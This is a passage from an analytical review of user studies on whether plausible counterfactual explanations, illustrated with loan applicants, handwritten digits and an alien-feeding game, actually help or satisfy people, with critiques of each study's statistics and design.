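Feasibility is close to plausibility as a change, but also covers whether the change is achievable. Consistency is the closest scale to plausibility as data, although a record can be free of contradictions and still be very rare. Trust concerns cause and effect. In principle, the scales could distinguish between the faults in the refused applicant's counterfactuals. For example, Case D, which makes her four years younger, should score badly on feasibility but well on consistency.

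Ratings on every pair of scales correlated significantly except complexity and fairness, and Domnich and colleagues suggest that people grade an explanation as a whole. They had deliberately varied the scenarios and the ratings still correlated, so the overlap in the 2026 study is probably not due only to its generator.

The averages in CounterEval are at least precise. After removing ten unreliable participants, Domnich and colleagues had 196 ratings for each scenario on each scale, so the standard error of each average is at most 0.18 on the 1-to-6 scale, however much individuals disagree. Average feasibility ranged from 1.34 to 5.11, so people clearly distinguished the least feasible scenarios from the most feasible.

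As one check for unreliable participants, Domnich and colleagues flagged anyone who rated a change in place of birth as feasible, though they removed only people who failed at least three checks. This is sensible, but it shows the limits of using ratings as the standard, because in the clearest cases the researchers judged the raters by a standard they already had, independent of the ratings.

### What makes people satisfied

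Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used the same data to test which ratings predict overall satisfaction. A linear model with the other seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and 72% on scenarios not used to fit it. Each extra point of feasibility or trust was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, with the other ratings held constant. The increase was 0.17 for completeness (whether the explanation sufficiently explains the outcome). Fairness made no clear difference.

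People may well want feasible counterfactuals above all, but these data can't establish that. Each person gave all eight ratings of a scenario in one sitting, so someone who liked it may have rated it highly on everything, and a generous rater will have given high marks throughout. Without feasibility and trust, the other five ratings still explained 58% of the variation, which is what we would expect if all of them partly reflected general approval. A stronger test would show people pairs of scenarios that differ only in feasibility.

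A factor analysis of the seven ratings supports this reading. Feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness all depended strongly on the same underlying factor, and the results imply a correlation of about 0.66 between feasibility and consistency. The ratings therefore don't separate plausibility as data from plausibility as a change very well. However, understandability mostly belonged to a second factor and complexity was also largely separate, so people can tell a clearly worded explanation from a good one.

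Domnich and colleagues also grouped raters by their patterns of answers and found that experience with machine learning (p = 0.030) and a medical background (p = 0.016) differed between the groups. The finding is tentative because they tested six characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. If it holds, doctors and online volunteers could rate the same generator differently, and studies would need to describe their raters when reporting plausibility ratings.

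### Language models trained to imitate the raters

Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so Domnich and colleagues also trained language models to predict them. They labelled each of the 240 average ratings (30 scenarios on eight scales) "low", "medium" or "high", and kept 48 for testing. GPT-4 was right 63% of the time without training on the ratings. Two versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model, reached 85% after training.

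The 85% comes from an easier test than most uses would involve, because the models had already seen the same scenarios with ratings on other scales. The ratings are correlated, so a model that has learned that a scenario scored "low" for trust can guess that it also scored "low" for feasibility. In a harder test, Domnich and colleagues held back six scenarios completely, and the best trained model reached 81%. The table shows how often that model, the larger Llama 3, was correct on the three scales closest to plausibility and on satisfaction.

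| Scale | Seen scenarios, untrained | Seen scenarios, trained | New scenarios, untrained | New scenarios, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Trust | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Satisfaction | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

("Seen" means that the training data contained the scenario's ratings on other scales.)

For new scenarios, training improved the model's accuracy only modestly on feasibility and not at all on trust. Much of the overall 81% accuracy comes from other scales, including understandability, where the trained model was always right. That scale was probably easy to predict because its average ratings ranged only from 3.92 to 5.58, so none could have been "low". Each figure in the table is based on six scenarios, so one more correct answer would add 17 percentage points.

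Current models would probably imitate the ratings better than GPT-4 and Llama 3, which date from 2023 and 2024. But a more accurate imitation would still only estimate how English-speaking online volunteers would rate counterfactuals similar to those in the training data. Such estimates are useful for sorting thousands of candidates before showing a few to real people, but they can't show that the volunteers are right. If the volunteers consider the record of the applicant who sold the film rights to her novel impossible, a perfect imitation will reject it too.

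Using the model inside a generator would be riskier, because the search would tend to select counterfactuals that the model rates too highly, as happens with density estimates. Domnich and colleagues warn that explanations could come to fit the model's ratings instead of being relevant to users. A lender who used such a model to generate counterfactuals would therefore need people to rate the results again.

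They also trained separate models on the answers of four individuals. Accuracy was about 90% for three of them and 66% for the fourth. A bank could in theory use this approach to predict what an individual applicant finds feasible, but each model in the experiment needed about 192 ratings from one person, so it would be easier to ask the applicant about the counterfactual directly.

### Counterfactuals that people make

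Delaney and colleagues had people produce the counterfactuals, reversing the usual procedure. They trained a network on handwritten digits, took 50 images it had misclassified, and showed them to 42 computer science students. For each image, students were told the network's answer and the correct one, for example that it had labelled a 5 as a 3. They then added or erased pixels with a drawing tool to help the network label the image correctly. Half of the students could make any changes they liked, and the other half were told to make the smallest changes needed. In a pilot, five more people edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as bicycles and pizzas.

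Delaney and colleagues compared the resulting 2,250 drawings with the output of four generators for the same images. The generators were the 2017 method, REVISE, the prototype method and CEM. The last two use an autoencoder to keep their changes close to the data.

People changed the digits far more than the 2017 method, CEM and the prototype method did. Only REVISE made changes of similar or greater size. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but their edits were still larger than those of the three generators. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it, while the generators made barely visible changes to a few pixels.

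Delaney and colleagues averaged all the drawings for each item so they could compare one human image with one generated image. The average image can't be farther from the original than the individual drawings are on average, so the comparison may understate how much people changed the originals. This makes the result on distance more convincing.

They also found that the human images were more similar to prototypes of the target class than any generator's images were. Similarity here depends on how the network would learn from each image, not on raw pixels. Averaging is a drawback for this result, because the average of 42 attempts at a 5 loses individual oddities and may look more typical than most of the attempts.

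Several of the scores for realism also favoured the human digits, but not all of them did.

| Source of the digits | Network's confidence ↑ | IM1 ↓ | LOF-based score ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 2017 method | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

The network was much more confident about the human digits. Their lead on IM1 is tiny, and REVISE did slightly better than people on the doodles. On the score based on the Local Outlier Factor, REVISE and the prototype method beat people on both datasets. If the human images are the standard for plausibility, this score ranks the generators in the wrong order, because REVISE does best on it even though the network was least confident about REVISE's digits.

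### Are these drawings a ground truth?

Delaney and colleagues call the drawings ground truth and treat comparison with them as a definitive test of whether generated counterfactuals are plausible. The drawings show what people produce when they have to correct a misread digit, but using them as the standard for plausibility requires several further assumptions, and the experiment supports only some of them.

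People may make large edits without preferring them. A generator can query the network after every small change and stop as soon as the answer flips. People get no such feedback in the procedure that Delaney and colleagues describe. A student who wanted to make the smallest sufficient change had to guess when the answer would flip, so drawing a clear 5 was the safe choice. An experiment that displayed the network's current answer during editing would show how much of the difference between human and generated edits remains.

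The task also made people more likely to produce typical images, because every original was already a 5 that the network had misclassified, and they only had to turn a poor 5 into a better one. Most counterfactual explanations change the true class, for instance from a refused applicant who would probably default to an approved one who would repay. We can't assume that people would aim for a typical member of the other class in such cases, since a refused applicant would learn little about her refusal from a typical approved borrower.

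Research on everyday counterfactual thinking seems to conflict with the drawings. According to *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, people keep their alternatives close to reality and make as few independent changes as they can. Delaney and colleagues suggest a good way to reconcile the two, which is that people do make minimal changes but count meaningful parts instead of pixels. A set of rotor blades is a single addition even if it covers a hundred pixels, just as the new job in case B is a single event. Designers of generators therefore have a reason to measure distance in units that people recognise, whether or not the drawings are a ground truth.

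People also don't list everything they would find plausible. The same review reports that they tend to change whatever was most unexpected, most under their control or most important to the outcome. A loan officer asked how the applicant's record would have had to differ might well write down only a higher income, even if the officer would also find an extra year in the job believable. When someone produces a counterfactual, that is good evidence that they find it a sensible alternative, but a counterfactual may be missing only because nobody thought of it.

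Digits are also unusually well suited to human-made counterfactuals, because every literate adult knows what a 5 looks like. Few people know which combinations of age, income and tenure are common among a bank's applicants, so people asked to invent records could produce combinations that hardly ever occur.

Most importantly, nobody in the experiment rated the drawings. Delaney and colleagues infer that people would prefer the kind of counterfactuals they make, which is likely for a rotor blade but is untested. They have published all the drawings, so other researchers could mix them with real and generated digits, hide their sources, and ask a second group of people which ones look like something a person would write.

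## Whether plausible counterfactuals help the people who use them

Researchers can also validate a plausibility score by testing whether people benefit more from high-scoring counterfactuals than from low-scoring ones, as they should if plausibility matters. This test doesn't require knowing whether any single counterfactual is truly plausible.

Our applicant might benefit from a counterfactual by learning how the model decides, finding the explanation satisfying, choosing it over another, feeling willing to act on it, or acting on it and getting the loan. Plausibility could help with some of these but not others. A counterfactual can be informative but useless as advice, as in the example of the model that favours tall applicants. A score may therefore measure plausibility correctly even if plausible counterfactuals don't help people learn. A fair test of whether plausibility helps also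 needs two sets of counterfactuals that differ in plausibility and little else, and these have proved hard to construct.

### Learning how the model works

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether a plausibility constraint helps people learn. They knew of no earlier user study that had done so. Participants played a game called Alien Zoo, in which each player starts with 10 aliens and feeds them up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grows or shrinks depending on how good the meal is. The game lasts 12 rounds, and after every second round players see which meals would have worked better.

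The hidden rule is that more of plant 2 makes the pack grow, but only if the meal also has one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect. A decision tree learned this rule from examples and ran the game. Half of the players saw the closest counterfactual to their own meal, and the other half saw a "plausible" one, which had to be a meal from the tree's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible group to do better, because repeatedly seeing representative meals might teach players what the data look like.

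Of the 100 people recruited online, 74 remained after checks for inattention. Those shown the closest counterfactuals ended up with more aliens in the game than those shown plausible ones, with standardised differences of 0.69 in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. The survey after the game showed no such advantage.

| | Closest (40 people) | Plausible (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant plants: correct judgements out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
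| Irrelevant plants: correct judgements out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Rating of how helpful the feedback was | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Rating of how usable the feedback was | 3.78 | 3.61 |

None of the differences in the table is significant. If anything, the plausible group was better at identifying which plants mattered, since only that group clearly scored above the 2.5 expected from guessing on the relevant ones. Players can apparently feed aliens well without being able to explain how, so even "learning the model" covers two separate outcomes.

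The result for pack size rests mainly on the last round. Judging by its t-statistic, the p-value of 0.012 for round 11 wasn't corrected for testing twelve rounds. Correction would raise it to about 0.14. (The paper seems to have swapped the t-statistics for rounds 11 and 12.) The difference in round 12 would still be significant after correction, but the groups didn't differ significantly over the whole game. Kuhl and colleagues call for a larger study to confirm the finding.

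Kuhl and colleagues chose an invented world so that no player would start with useful or misleading knowledge. This also removes the background knowledge people normally use to judge plausibility. A loan applicant knows that most pay rises are modest and that nobody of 19 has spent 15 years in a job. A new player has no idea what aliens usually eat, so every counterfactual seems equally likely. Every change is also possible, because players can pick any number of leaves and changing the amount of one plant doesn't affect another. The game therefore can't test plausibility as a change, or any judgement that depends on background knowledge. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players could judge only by similarity, in which case the closest counterfactuals may have seemed more plausible.

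Even plausibility as data meant little in this game, because the full dataset contained every possible meal equally often. The researchers trained the tree on a small sample of it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The sample had 10,922 records, so it covered at most a third of the 32,768 possible meals. Meals missing from the sample were just as common in the full dataset as meals included in it. The "plausible" group therefore got counterfactuals that were farther away but no more realistic.

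Distance alone could explain why the plausible group did worse. Suppose a player serves three leaves of plant 2 and nothing else. The closest counterfactual might add one leaf of plant 4, which shows exactly what was missing. If that meal isn't in the sample, a player in the plausible group sees a different one that may also change plants 1 and 3, and can't tell which change mattered. The experiment is good evidence that small changes help novices find out how a model works, but much weaker evidence about the effect of realism.

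Two later experiments suggest that the amount of information in a counterfactual strongly affects how much people learn from it. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, gave 252 people explanations of refused loans. Some saw a single point, such as an applicant income of $854, and others saw a region in which the model was guaranteed to approve the loan, such as any income between $412 and $1,013. Each type came as a table of numbers, as text or as a diagram, which made six groups.

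Participants then answered twelve questions about which change would get a loan approved, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a refusal. People given regions got 9.24 right on average, against 5.46 for people given points. Guessing would give about 4.3 if the second kind of question had two possible answers and the third had four, so people learned rather little from the points. Regions also increased people's satisfaction, their trust and their sense of understanding (18.3 against 13.5 out of 25). The form of presentation made no clear difference to understanding, although people given diagrams finished about two minutes faster than people given text.

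Part of this gap comes from the questions asked. Someone given a region knows that any application inside it will succeed, whereas someone given only a point must guess how close to it an application has to be. But a real applicant has to make the same guess, because she will rarely reach the exact income in the letter.

VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately mixed intuitive changes with counterintuitive ones rather than varying plausibility. They told participants not to rely on their assumptions and paid a bonus for correct answers. Like the alien world, this design keeps prior knowledge out of the task. Comparing scores on the intuitive and counterintuitive explanations would come closer to testing whether believable counterfactuals are easier to learn from.

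Röber and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2026. They randomly assigned people to receive point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores, or no explanation. Compared with no explanation, only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model and their demonstrated trust in it. If people learn little from a single point, making that point more realistic may not help them much.

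### Satisfaction

People may prefer plausible counterfactuals even if they don't learn more from them. *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) compared the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues with CARE, a generator designed to stay near real data, keep related features consistent and respect limits on what can change. The researchers fixed gender and race in CARE and allowed age only to rise. The 135 respondents judged explanations for a stranger called Charlie, who either earned too little or was about to fail a course. Of these, 113 preferred CARE and 22 preferred the 2017 method. Respondents also found CARE's suggestions less surprising, more realistic to act on and more sensible.

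The comparison favoured CARE in two ways unrelated to plausibility. Everyone saw CARE first, and CARE offered five suggestions while the 2017 method offered only one, which can look meagre after five. Spreitzer and colleagues chose this order so that the 2017 method couldn't influence the ratings of CARE, but seeing CARE first could still influence the ratings of the 2017 method.

On the student data, CARE did significantly better than the 2017 method on every rating question. On the Adult income data, it did better only on the number and variety of suggestions. There was no significant difference in how realistic or sensible the suggestions seemed, and the 2017 method was slightly ahead on whether Charlie could act on them.

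Spreitzer and colleagues examined the explanations and found a likely reason. The 2017 method often changed only age. It made the students younger, which is impossible, and the Adult earners older, which happens without any effort. So people seem to object when a counterfactual makes someone younger, as in case D, where our applicant is 29 instead of 33, but accept one that makes someone older. This evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets also differ in their number of features and in what is at stake. If the explanation is right, a rule that age can't fall might have given the 2017 method much of CARE's advantage.

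Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, ran a more even comparison of three generators that differ in how strictly they keep to the data. DiCE makes small changes and may produce unrealistic records. FACE moves from one real record to a similar one until it reaches a record with the desired decision, so its counterfactuals always exist in the data. The researchers' own method is between the two in strictness. Each online respondent compared explanations from two methods twelve times, picking the more "satisfying" one each time. The researchers expected respondents to prefer FACE most and DiCE least.

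| Dataset | Comparisons | Tendencies in people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 430 | middle method over FACE (p = 0.062) and over DiCE (p = 0.149) |
| LUCAS (lung cancer, synthetic) | 481 | DiCE over FACE (p = 0.014) and over the middle method (p = 0.065); middle method over FACE (p = 0.119) |
| Adult income | 573 | FACE over DiCE (p = 0.084) |

Only one of these differences is significant, and it goes against the prediction. On LUCAS, the methods ranked in the reverse of the order Williams and colleagues expected. If the 481 comparisons were spread evenly over the three pairs of methods, the significant difference, with a p-value of 0.014, corresponds to a split of only about 60 to 40. That difference would not remain significant after a strict correction for nine tests, and the tests appear to treat twelve answers from one person as independent. The safest reading is that no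 method had a large advantage anywhere.

The reasons people gave show what else they considered. In the credit data, respondents gave more detail as the main reason for 28 choices and fewer changes for only 2. In the Adult data, the figures were at least 40 and 8. On LUCAS, some respondents thought about which condition they would rather have. One wrote, "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day."

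Respondents also found some real records implausible. One objected to a FACE explanation that listed a doctorate for someone in tech support, and another objected to a FACE explanation in which a person with yellow fingers didn't smoke. FACE takes its counterfactuals from the dataset, so both cases were plausible as data.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, satisfaction overlapped heavily with plausibility ratings, so satisfaction is a weak check on those ratings.

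### Choosing between two routes

Distance formulas are supposed to measure how hard it would be for a person to make the changes a counterfactual describes. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do this in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. In a pilot, 20 people each saw 20 refused loan applications and chose the more acceptable of two counterfactuals for each one. They picked the closer counterfactual in 63.81% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so proximity predicted their choices only weakly.

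The pairs weren't typical, however, because the researchers included a pair only if plain proximity favoured one option and proximity with their own feature weights favoured the other. Proximity might do better on ordinary pairs, in which one option is often closer by any measure.

The participants' comments showed that they disagreed about which changes were hard. One ranked a lower loan amount as the easiest change, and another ranked it as the hardest. So in the main study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated separate weights for each of 41 people. In a first session, each person chose between two routes in 25 scenarios. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every feature a strength β and assumes that

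P(person prefers changing feature i to changing feature j) = e^(βᵢ) / (e^(βᵢ) + e^(βⱼ))

A feature that someone readily changes gets a high β and therefore a low cost. If our applicant's employer has frozen pay, for example, her choices should result in a high cost for changing her income. A route that requires a small raise could then count as farther away than one that requires a much smaller loan.

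In a second session, people chose the option with the lower personal cost 80.2% of the time when the other option was closer by plain proximity. To find people's limits, the interviewers kept enlarging a change that the person had accepted, for instance from an income of $5,500 to $6,000 and then $6,500, until the person switched to the other route or rejected both. Everyone had limits. One participant ruled out credit scores above 780 because these would take years of on-time payments. Another couldn't see their income rising more than 20% without a new job.

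Choudhury and colleagues combined the two findings in a two-stage model. A person first discards every route that exceeds one of their limits, then takes the easiest of those left, judged by their personal weights. The model predicted 84.37% of choices, but that is 27 correct predictions in only 32 of the 369 scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 95%. In those 32 scenarios both routes had passed the first stage, so the figure tests the personal weights and not the limits. The researchers derived the model from the same data and warn that it may be overfitted. The 63.81% came from other people and other pairs, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure how much the model improves on proximity.

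The study is about cost and acceptability. It doesn't test whether people prefer plausible counterfactuals, because the researchers had already excluded the implausible ones. For example, they only allowed income and credit score to increase. They also generated the loan data by drawing each feature independently, so an applicant's income was unrelated to their education or credit score, and a combination that would be odd in real life was only as unlikely as its separate values made it. The study's closest link to the other meanings of realism is the limits, which show what each person considers achievable. These differ too much between people for one plausibility score to capture.

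Asking every applicant 25 questions to learn how hard each change would be for them is difficult at scale. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of estimating this difficulty in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*. They also found that Bradley-Terry models did best, but only after they added many more comparisons labelled by language models. Such labels can supply general knowledge about which changes are hard, but not facts about one applicant's situation, such as a pay freeze at their employer.

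### Willingness to act

People may not act on a suggested change even if they prefer it to another. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, asked 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan whether they would accept suggested changes and whether they would act on them. Participants entered their own details and imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. The imaginary lender refused any loan above a quarter of that income, so every participant was rejected. Each then saw five suggestions at different distances from their own profile.

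Acceptance didn't correlate with distance. People were most willing to act on counterfactuals at the smallest distance, and roughly equally willing at all larger distances. If this holds for real lenders, the closest counterfactual has some advantage as advice, but choosing a fairly distant one over a very distant one has no benefit.

All the suggestions came from a pool of 4,057 real profiles, so they were all plausible as data. Rules also prevented impossible changes, such as losing a degree or years of service. Because plausibility was always high, the study could look at distance separately, but it can't show whether implausible suggestions would have put people off. The rules didn't limit how long a change would take, so a suggestion could move someone from less than a year of service to more than twenty.

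The choice of features may also have weakened the link with distance. The suggestions could draw on sixteen features, including job title, teleworking hours and use of the Facebook app, but not income, which was the only thing the lender's hidden rule depended on. A participant who doubted that installing an app would lead to a car loan was right, and that doubt has little to do with how many other things the suggestion changed.

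Tominaga and colleagues also discuss earlier work with an interactive system, in which people considered recourse more actionable when it required fewer changes and the changes were more controllable. That system seems to be *GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023), which lets users say how difficult each change would be and which values they would accept. Whether a change is achievable depends partly on whether the person can control it, so this result is consistent with the limits that Choudhury and colleagues found.

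### Acting on the advice

None of these studies tracked whether people who acted on a counterfactual got the decision they wanted. Records of how people change without advice can't fill this gap, and neither can stated willingness, since people often fail to do what they intend. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) states that the field still lacks evaluation on real users because researchers would have to create a realistic situation in which someone feels unfairly treated by a machine's decision about their own life.

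A lender refuses people every day, so it could test this on real applicants. It could randomly send half of its refused applicants the closest valid counterfactual and the other half the closest one that passes a plausibility test, then record who gets a loan within a year. If 10% of the first group and 13% of the second got loans, the lender would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than any of the experiments above had, but a large bank could manage it.

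The lender should also record who tried to follow the advice. Plausible counterfactuals might help because more people attempt the change, or because more of those who attempt it succeed, and the two cases would need different improvements. The main comparison would still have to include everyone who got a letter, because the people who try may be more determined in one group than in the other.
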